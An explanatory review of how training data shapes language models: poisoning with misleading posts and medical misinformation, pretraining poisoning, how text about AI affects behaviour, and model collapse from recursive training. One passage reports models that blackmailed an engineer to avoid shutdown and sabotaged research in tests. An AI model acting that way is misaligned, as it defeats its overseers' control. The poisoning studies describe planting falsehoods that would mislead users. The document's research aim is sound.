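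Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Other copies received corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in the same places. They trained three models for each condition and gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts falsely claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected text and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false claims came in response to the ten requests that didn't mention arson. The three models trained on the misleading posts made 2, 5 and 8 false claims, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

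Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others spoke of 13, 18 or 133 arrests, and a fact-checker searching for the original figure would have missed them. To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately:

| Number in passages | Wording in passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
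| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording alone, even when the correct number appeared beside it. This suggests that a model can also learn a slanted framing from text whose figures are all correct.

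With further training, the models trained on the original posts repeated the exact false number less often, but some of its effect remained. Replies saying that 183 people had been charged fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, and most of the replies that changed gave 133 instead. The true count was 24. When the researchers checked each reply against limits of 50 and 100, both above the true count, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Wrong results were also common after training on neutral text (68 of 96) and corrected text (48 of 96), so the misleading posts account for only some of them.

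Correct information in the prompt helped. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the legal categories in the question, none of 12 answers from the affected models claimed arson arrests, although some still gave the wrong number of charges. Retrieving a good source might therefore suppress a learned falsehood.

### How small a share can matter

The capital experiments used far more false text than would normally support an error in training data. In the runs with the two smallest models at the higher dose, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, with 1,000 false statements about each country and 465 retained true ones.

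Much smaller shares can still have an effect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training set with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to a review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The review also describes a defence that checks a model's output against a structured database of medical knowledge. This defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

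The medical study's figure of 0.001% can't be compared directly with the 10% used by Churina and colleagues, whose models mostly resisted the false text. Churina and colleagues counted false statements as a share of all the statements about the same facts, whereas the medical study counted them as a share of the entire training set. In a set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, which could exceed everything else the set contains about a rare condition. There is almost no true text to counter false claims about an invented disease such as bixonimania. The total amount of false text on the web is therefore a poor guide to which facts are at risk, since a few pages could dominate an obscure subject and have no visible effect on a popular one.

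Most experiments so far have added false text by further training a finished model, so the falsehoods came last in training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead mixed false text into the pretraining data and found that changes to what a model asserted could survive post-training when they controlled 0.1% of the data. Such studies place the harmful text directly in the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trace whether text that outsiders add to ordinary websites survives the extraction and filtering that turn web pages into training data. Both kinds of study deal with deliberate attacks, in which the false texts support one another. A chatbot's accidental errors would usually be more scattered, so the same amount of false text would probably have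 less effect on what a model says about any one fact.

### Text about how AI behaves

Training text can also change how a model acts, even when the text makes no false claim about the world. Models learn from news, research and fiction about AI, much of which depicts systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material makes a model more likely to act the same way. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% model-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

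They then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against the developers' intentions.

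| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected answers to questions without matching documents. The difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one, so stories about dangerous AI in pretraining do not necessarily produce a worse assistant. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and they tested choices between two written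 options, which is very different from acting in the world.

They also found that adding documents only in roughly the last tenth of training changed the base models more than spreading about ten times as many throughout. The same may be true of false facts. If so, experiments that add falsehoods to a finished model overstate the effect of mixing them in from the start.

Anthropic has seen a similar effect in its own, much more capable models. In an earlier test that placed models in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened largely because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't prepare the model well for acting through software tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect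 of an AI, probably in part through science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together with openly fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful attempts. The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of them to show good "mental health", such as staying calm in a difficult conversation, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked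 just as well.

The result does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could improve a model's conduct whatever the cause. Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices in their experiment, though in a much smaller model. Language models wrote the added documents in both studies, so one model's fiction can influence how another behaves.

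## How rare knowledge is lost when models train on model output

A model can lose knowledge by training on model output even if none of that output is false. Any collection of text leaves out some rare words, facts and views by chance. If one model learns from that collection and then generates the training text for the next one, the second model cannot learn what was missing, and its output will leave out a little more.

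The loss of rare knowledge is the first stage of model collapse, an idea that comes from the 2023 preprint *The Curse of Recursion*. Later researchers have used the term in several other senses. The version published in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tail of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. The mathematics below assumes replacement, meaning that each generation trains only on text from the one before.

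### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse mainly to sampling error. A finite sample of text never exactly matches the distribution it came from, and rare items are affected most because a few chance omissions can remove them altogether. This error would disappear with unlimited text.

A model may also be too simple for its data. Suppose a biologist measures the wingspans of two bird species, one small and one large, and fits a single bell curve to all the measurements. The curve peaks between the two groups, at a wingspan that no bird has, and more measurements would not fix this. Without other errors, the fit gets no worse after the first generation, because a second bell curve fitted to the first one's output can match the first exactly.

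The last source is imperfect learning. A training algorithm may fail to find the best weights even when the model could represent the data perfectly, for example because it tends towards certain kinds of solution.

These errors can offset or reinforce each other. A more flexible model can follow real patterns more closely, but it can also reproduce chance features of its training sample. In the bird example, the largest and smallest wingspans would disappear in early collapse. By late collapse, the two species might have merged into one narrow group.

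### Why a rare word cannot come back

The simplest case is a model that counts how often each word appears and then writes by drawing words at random with those frequencies. It can represent any set of frequencies and it learns them perfectly, so sampling is the only source of error. A word with frequency p is missing from a sample of n words with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A word expected to appear once (p = 1/n) has about a 37% chance of never appearing, for any large n. The chance is about 5% for a word expected three times and 90% for a word expected 0.1 times. Once a word is missing, the next model gives it a frequency of zero, so no later generation can write it.

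On average, this process keeps a word's frequency the same, whether the word is common or rare. A word expected to appear once disappears 37% of the time, but when it survives it appears 1.6 times on average. Rare words are still lost because later rounds can reverse a rise in frequency but not a disappearance. Population geneticists call this neutral drift. In a small population, rare gene variants can die out by chance even if they are no worse than the common ones.

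Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that a simple language model of this kind is certain to be left with only one word after enough rounds, and that each word's chance of being the last one equals its original frequency. Their measure of diversity is equivalent to the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, which on average is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round.

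In their model, n is the number of training examples for one context, meaning the words just before the one to be predicted. Even a huge body of text may contain only a few sentences that name the mayor of a particular small town, so n is small there and the range of possible answers can narrow quickly. But their model learns each context separately, whereas a real language model uses what it learns in one context to predict words in similar ones.

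Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word is likely to last. If it appears c times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is close to

1 − exp(−c × g(k))

Here g(1) = 1, and each later value is g(k + 1) = 1 − exp(−g(k)). The value of g(k) always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The formula gives these chances of survival:

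| Appearances in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

A word that appears ten times as often as another lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues therefore expect that models which learn nearly as well as this one could go through very many rounds before losing fairly common words and phrases. Their predictions also held in simulations of models that take the preceding words into account, which generated a million tokens per round.

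More training text helps preserve a word if it adds more uses of that word. But even a very large collection contains items that appear only once, and in the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, base models tend to get facts that appear once wrong. Recursive training is therefore most dangerous for knowledge that models are already likely to get wrong.

### Why the range narrows and the average wanders

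The same kind of loss affects quantities, such as the wingspans of a single species. Suppose each generation draws n values from a bell curve, or Gaussian, and fits a new curve to them for the next generation to draw from. A Gaussian's mean is its centre, and its variance, σ², measures its spread.

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the observed sample most probable. It sets the variance to the average squared distance between the values and their own mean. Because the sample's mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, the estimate tends to be slightly too small. Its expected value is 1 − 1/n times the true variance, so after k rounds the expected variance is

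σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero. This happens because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, 75% of it remains, even though the two changes average zero. A few chains of models end up with a very large variance, which keeps the average variance across chains constant while almost all the others narrow. With n = 100, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, even with the correction.

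Larger samples also slow this down. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before the spread nearly disappears grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no other way of estimating the curve can do fundamentally better without help from outside the loop.

The mean drifts for a different reason, which is that random sampling errors accumulate. The sample mean is right on average, but in any one round it is off by a random amount, typically about σ/√n. With n = 100, that is a tenth of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The next generation samples around the wrong mean and adds its own error. Nothing corrects these errors, because later generations are not trained on the original data.

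As the curve narrows, the misses become smaller, and the mean eventually settles, usually in the wrong place. Under maximum likelihood, its expected squared distance from the starting point after k rounds is

σ² × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ)

This equals the variance that the curve is expected to have lost. The curve eventually shrinks to a single point, which is typically about as far from the original mean as a random draw from the original data.

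### The first test on a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after further training on the real articles.

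They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block, and trained the next model only on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs. Perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points, a large loss, though the later models were still far better than the untrained starting point of 115. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

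One example shows the loss. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and roughly doubled the perplexity compared with the original experiment.

More of the later models' output was text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of the tail. But some of it was text that the original model would almost never have produced, so the later models were also adding errors of their own.

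The experiment does not show how much of this came from sampling error. The researchers generated text with beam search, which follows several promising continuations and keeps the most probable one. This would thin out unusual wording even if the model had learned perfectly. Two other features of the setup would tend to limit the loss. The prompts came from real articles, so some human text influenced every round, and each generation started from a model already trained on the real articles. Shumailov and colleagues note that collapse could be worse in practice.

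### How much chance explains

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) separated chance from the other causes. Le first used trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it, because their contents can be counted exactly. The first generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation learned from an equally long text written by the one before it.

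Le defined rare words as those outside the 1,000 most common. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% as many of Darwin's rare words as at the start, and 18% as many of Melville's. Le compared these results with a simulation of neutral drift, which drew words at random according to their frequencies in the previous text and ignored grammar and meaning. The simulation predicted the same percentages, with no parameter fitted to the results.

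The formula from Suresh and colleagues gives a similar figure. A word that appears once has a 14% probability of surviving 12 rounds, and a word that appears twice has a 25% probability. So chance is enough to explain the loss of rare words in trigram models.

Neural networks behaved differently. In each generation, Le trained a small network from scratch to write Darwin's text one character at a time. After six generations, only 4% of the rare words remained in the training text. Much of the loss came in the first round, when the network misspelled most of the rare words. Imperfect learning therefore added to the loss from sampling error.

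OPT-125m, by contrast, lost fewer rare words than expected from drift. Le avoided both complications of the original experiment by having the model write without prompts and drawing each token at random from the model's own probabilities. After ten generations trained only on model output, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected from drift. The model still got worse at predicting human text, and its perplexity rose from 47 to 102. Mixing in fresh human text made perplexity level off at a lower value.

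The extra words probably appeared because Le restarted every generation from the original pretrained weights. Meta had trained OPT-125m on a much larger body of text, so the model could still produce a word that the previous generation had left out. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a similar pattern. When each generation restarted from the same base model, the output narrowed only mildly, but it kept narrowing over 50 generations.

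Le tested this explanation on research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, all written after OPT's pretraining. Some chains restarted from the pretrained weights in each generation, and others continued from the previous generation's weights. All received 30% fresh text. Le compared them with models trained only on fresh text:

| Starting weights for each generation | Typical drop in probability given to correct rare words | What happened in later generations |
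| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pretrained weights | 38% | Levelled off |
| Previous generation's weights | 56% | Kept getting worse |

For common words, the drop in the restarted models was only 19%. The loss was therefore greater for rare words, both in the model's own predictions and in the text it wrote. This supports the idea that pretrained weights act as a reserve, although Le did not make the same comparison for the chain that kept 59% of its words without fresh text. The reserve can hold only what the pretraining text contained, so if future pretraining text has already lost many rare words, restarting from weights trained on it will not bring them back.

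Selecting the most probable text removes many more rare words than selecting text at random. Le had OPT-125m generate twice as much text as needed and kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. Only 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Beam search also favors probable text, so rare wording may have disappeared faster in the original experiment than it would have under random sampling.

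### When facts go before fluency

A model can keep a rare word and still lose the facts connected with it. Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. In the version where nobody moved, a model that was restarted from the pretrained weights and trained on 30% fresh text in each round named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for a model trained only on fresh text.

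Accuracy on the 200 people whom the text mentioned most often was largely unaffected. Assuming the model still had nearly all of those right, it was right about only one in ten of the others, compared with about half for the model trained on fresh text. In this case, continuing from the previous generation's weights raised overall accuracy to 65%, because each generation could add new facts to those it had already learned.

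*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked at facts about the real world, using Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. In each generation, the model continued short passages from WikiText-2. The researchers then trained the next generation on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% continuations, with real passages making up any remainder.

They followed the models for about 15 generations and tested them on 500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The questions covered geography, history, religion and general facts. With four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. Keisha and colleagues describe three stages:

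| Stage | Factual accuracy | Form of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Mostly holds up | Correct format |
| B | Falls | Correct format, often with high confidence |
| C | Close to guessing, at 28% or below | Incoherent |

With 25% synthetic text, the models reached stage B only in later generations. With 50%, they reached it around the middle of the experiment. With 100%, they reached it early and then went on to stage C.

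One question asked what the Spanish wanted in America, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. The correct answer was to expand the territory under Spanish control. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the fourth-generation model answered correctly and gave its answer a probability of 94.5%. The sixth-generation model answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, gave that answer a probability of 93.6%, and added that this was explicitly stated in the text. A reader could not have told from the answer's confidence or style that it was wrong.

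The prompt format also affected the results. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy on US history fell to about the level of guessing by generation 6 when the prompt began with three solved examples, but not until about generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. Some of what looks like lost knowledge may therefore be the model getting worse at handling a particular format. The Cortés question also tests reading, since the passage contains evidence for the answer.

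The study's figures should be treated with some caution. Keisha and colleagues report average accuracies of 72%, 58% and 41% for the three prompt formats, but their graph of the same experiment only goes up to 35%. They also list different answers to the Cortés question from the starting model in different conditions, although training had not yet begun. The broad pattern, in which wrong answers appeared while the writing was still coherent, is more credible than the exact generation at which each stage began.

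Other experiments suggest that the loss depends on how much synthetic text a model receives and for how long. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, continued a model's pretraining over repeated rounds and found a consistent drop in accuracy when the synthetic share was high. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe fluency as the last ability a model loses, but found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text in their small test. Their synthetic text did not come from repeated rounds of training, so the test does not rule out a loss that builds up over generations.

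### Why fluent prose can hide lost knowledge

Drift is one reason to expect fluency to last longer than facts. Grammar and common phrases appear in almost every document, so a model sees many examples of them in each round of training. A fact about a small town may appear in only one or two sentences. If the model loses that fact, it can still write a grammatical sentence about the town, but it may replace the correct name or date with a more common one.

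Perplexity, a standard measure of language models, can miss this loss because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in a hundred carries a particular kind of fact, and the model loses most of those facts, so its typical probability for the correct token in those places falls from 50% to 1%. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 4%, for instance from 34 to 35.4.

Testing a model on its own writing can be even more misleading. When Keisha and colleagues trained a model only on synthetic text, its perplexity on its own output stayed fairly stable from generation 5 to generation 10, while its vocabulary narrowed and it got worse at predicting human text. A passage from generation 5 read smoothly but connected Port Royal, best known as a harbour in Jamaica, with islands in the Indian Ocean. By generation 8, the model was obviously repeating a phrase about neighbouring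 kingdoms.

Computer code can similarly keep its form while losing correctness. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained models on programs the models had written. In one set of runs, each model judged which of its own programs were good enough to use in the next round. It accepted more of them over time, even as its scores on programming tests fell. Checking that the programs compiled kept them syntactically valid, but it did not stop the models from getting worse at the tasks.

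A better test for lost facts keeps the writing the same and changes only the fact. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes one such test, in which a model compares a true sentence with a false one. In one pair, the true sentence describes an album as the metal band Slayer's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin, and the false one describes it as their first. Both sentences are equally fluent, so a model that has kept only its fluency can't reliably identify the true one.

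## When recursive training does not ruin the model

In most experiments where models lost rare words and facts, each generation trained only or mainly on text produced by the previous one. Developers normally keep their old text, collect more and filter both. Researchers disagree about whether collapse threatens the models people use, partly because of this difference and partly because they define "collapse" differently.

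### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

| Definition | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic error | Average error on real data rises sharply |
| Any extra error | Average error is higher than with real data alone |
| Unbounded error | Average error keeps growing without limit |
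| Vanishing variety | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling | Adding data no longer improves the model as real data would |
| Lost or merged groups | Distinct kinds of data disappear or blend together |
| Lost tail | Rare cases disappear |
| Invented content | The model produces things that the real data would not contain |

Researchers using different definitions have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on data that included its own pictures of faces. By the fifth generation its error had doubled, and then it levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer is an author of both papers.)

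The definition of collapse also matters for the best-known language-model experiment, in which Shumailov and colleagues retrained OPT-125m on its own continuations of Wikipedia articles. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in one version the error rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the model had collapsed only in the sense of inventing content, and had not lost the rare items in the tail of its distribution. The second part of that conclusion is doubtful, because average error can hide the loss of rare items. When Le counted rare words in a similar experiment with the same model, about 40% of them had disappeared after ten generations.

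Their main objection is to the assumption that each round's training data replaces the earlier data. Existing internet text remains available after a model is trained, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They also calculate how long total collapse would take in the simple model that only counts words. The number of rounds is proportional to the amount of text, so with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But that estimate is for the final stage of collapse, when only one word is left. In the same simple model, a word that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the collection.

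Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, but they expect some rare data to disappear and cannot tell how much or how quickly. They add that the harm often falls on minority groups. As far as they knew, researchers had worked out how keeping or replacing old data affects average error, but not how it affects the other kinds of collapse.

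### What changes when old text stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and age. The first model learns from T real examples, each with d inputs and an output that contains random noise with variance σ². The model then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those.

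An earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown that under replacement the expected error of the nth model, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if every batch stays in the training data, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the squared error that each new batch adds shrinks fast enough. When the tenth batch arrives, it makes up only a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted formula a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

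Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could by itself explain the benefit. To separate the two effects, the researchers considered a third arrangement, in which the latest model produces an entirely new set as large as the accumulated one. The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing set | Accumulation |
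| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the error grows slowly but without limit. Ott (2025) similarly proves in *Context Collapse* that simple models collapse unless they keep training on the old data or the new datasets grow fast enough.

A bounded error is a modest guarantee, because every later model in this calculation is still worse than the first. A hundred batches of real examples would instead have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value. The calculation also can't show whether recursive training loses rare inputs, because every round reuses the same real inputs and the model supplies only the outputs.

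Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation started from scratch and wrote as many stories as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on held-out stories rose with each generation. By the eighth, a model with 125 million weights produced nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. As in the regression, training on a growing set of only new stories slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

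Simple children's stories have a small vocabulary and few rare facts to lose. The researchers' test on photographs of faces was less reassuring. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared, as would be expected if the model were losing the tail of the distribution.

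Le also tested accumulation on trigram models. Because accumulation keeps the original book in the training text, every rare word was still there after 12 generations. Perplexity on human text rose by 30% to 40%, whereas under replacement it rose 7.7-fold for Darwin's book and 4.1-fold for Melville's.

Developers may not be able to train on all the text they have kept. If they draw a fixed amount from a growing collection, each original page is less likely to be included with each round of training. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be closer to practice than training on everything accumulated. In experiments the error seemed to stabilise, but when they wrote, nobody had proved that it must always do so.

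### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Other theorems appear to contradict one another. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that models can stay accurate even as the real share of their data shrinks towards zero. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, find that a single outside data point in each round can be enough to prevent collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even a small synthetic share can stop a model from benefiting from more data. All three can be right, because they make different assumptions and ask different questions:

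| Work | Training data | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barzilai and Shamir | All earlier data, plus a new synthetic batch each round | Does the model stay close to the truth? | Yes, if the batches are large enough and the model is smooth |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | The latest model's output, plus at least one outside example each round | Does the model keep any variety? | Often, though it may be inaccurate |
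| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed mixture of real data and data from a flawed source | Does more of the same mixture keep helping? | Not beyond a certain point |

Barzilai and Shamir study maximum-likelihood fitting. Each of T rounds adds n examples from the latest model to everything before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the fitted and the true parameters is at most

C × √(log(4d/δ)/n)

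Here d is the number of parameters and C depends on the type of model. The number of rounds, T, does not appear in the bound because, as in the regression, later batches make up ever smaller shares of the data and their random errors partly cancel. T affects only the minimum batch size, which has to grow with a power of the logarithm of T, and so very slowly.

The proof assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the output, and that the data determine the parameters. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. However, they do not calculate C for a language model, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how much text is enough.

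Barzilai and Shamir also show that collapse can be very fast without the smoothness assumption. In one example, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The permitted models include that exact distribution, but any model that gives less probability to the top of the range must also allow occasional stray numbers between 2 and 3. The largest of n real numbers falls slightly short of 1, so the best-fitting model gives less probability to the small gap above it. This first model is nearly perfect, but there is roughly a one-in-five chance that its n outputs include a stray number. If so, the next model places a tall, narrow spike of probability on that number and ends up far from the real distribution, even though all the real numbers are still in the training data. Barzilai and Shamir call such examples artificial, and doubt that collapse this fast could happen in a model without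 sudden jumps.

Jangjoo and colleagues let the old data go. Each round uses M examples from the latest model and m from outside, where M can be far larger than m. They study exponential families, a class of relatively simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. With no outside data, maximum-likelihood fitting always ends in collapse. With outside data, the parameters θ keep moving but can settle into a stable pattern, in which the long-run probability of each setting is proportional to

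exp(−2m × D(θ))

D(θ) measures how far the model's distribution is from the outside distribution. M cancels because a larger batch of model output reduces the outside example's influence and the random drift by the same factor.

A stable model can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model has to estimate the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, it already knows. The formula implies that the typical error settles at σ/√(2m), where m is the number of outside values added in each round. With one outside value per round, the error is about 0.7σ, the same as from averaging two real observations, even if each round also includes a million synthetic values. Reducing it to a hundredth of σ would take 5,000 outside values in every round.

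Estimates are worse for rare events. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run distribution of a model's estimates of how often an event happens. If the event happens on average 0.01 times per observation and each round includes one outside observation, their formula implies that the estimate is less than a hundredth of the true rate about 85% of the time. A later outside observation can raise the estimate again, so the collapse is not permanent.

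King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), which announced the work's publication in *Physical Review Letters*, suggests that one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". The 2025 preprint makes a narrower claim, in which the result depends on the model and the outside data. Large neural networks also have far more parameters than the classical theory assumes, according to the preprint, and tests on such networks were still to come when the university made its announcement.

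Dohmatob and colleagues study a single model rather than a loop. As Barzilai and Shamir describe the setting, the model learns from a mixture in which some outputs follow the true rule and others follow a wrong one. Suppose the true rule multiplies the input by 1 and the wrong one multiplies it by 0.9. If a tenth of the examples follow the wrong rule, the fitted multiplier approaches 0.99 as the number of examples grows. If only one in a thousand does, it approaches 0.9999. In both cases more data eventually stop helping, but in the second the remaining error may be too small to matter. Barzilai and Shamir avoid this limit because in their setting larger batches also improve the models that produce the synthetic data.

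### How much outside text is enough

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data, which varies from task to task. Le's experiments suggest a more gradual trade-off. Le replaced part of the model output in each round with fresh human text and discarded the earlier training text. The table shows the results after 12 generations of trigram models trained on Darwin's book and ten generations of OPT-125m, whose perplexity started at 47:

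| Fresh text per round | Rare words left, trigram model | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Rare words left, OPT-125m | Perplexity, OPT-125m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | None | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 15% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 89% | 52 |

With 10% fresh text, the trigram models' training text contained about three times as many rare words as the fresh part supplied, because copying preserved many of the words that earlier rounds had added. With every fresh share in the table, the number of rare words eventually stopped falling, but none of the shares kept them all. Whether a share is safe therefore depends on how many rare words a developer is willing to lose.

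### Filters and verifiers

Most developers select from synthetic text before using it, but a bad selection rule can be worse than none. Keeping only the output to which OPT-125m assigned the highest probability removed nearly all its rare words and made its writing repetitive. Samples from the final model had 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 after random selection.

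Le compared more rules on the trigram models. Each model wrote twice as much text as the next one needed, and a filter chose half of it. These are the results for Darwin's book after 12 generations:

| Text the filter kept | Rare words left | Rise in perplexity on human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7-fold |
| The half most probable to the model itself | 24% | 7.9-fold |
| The half most probable to a model of human text | 2% | 11.2-fold |
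| The half with most phrases in common with human text | 3% | 107.5-fold |
| The half richest in rare words | 56% | 12.3-fold |

Both filters that used resemblance to human text as a test of quality removed nearly every rare word, because typical sentences score well on such a test and unusual ones look like mistakes. The opposite rule kept more rare words but also the errors around them. These filters ran in every generation, with no human text added. Le notes that Zhu and colleagues found little effect from a similar phrase-matching rule when they mixed synthetic data with human data.

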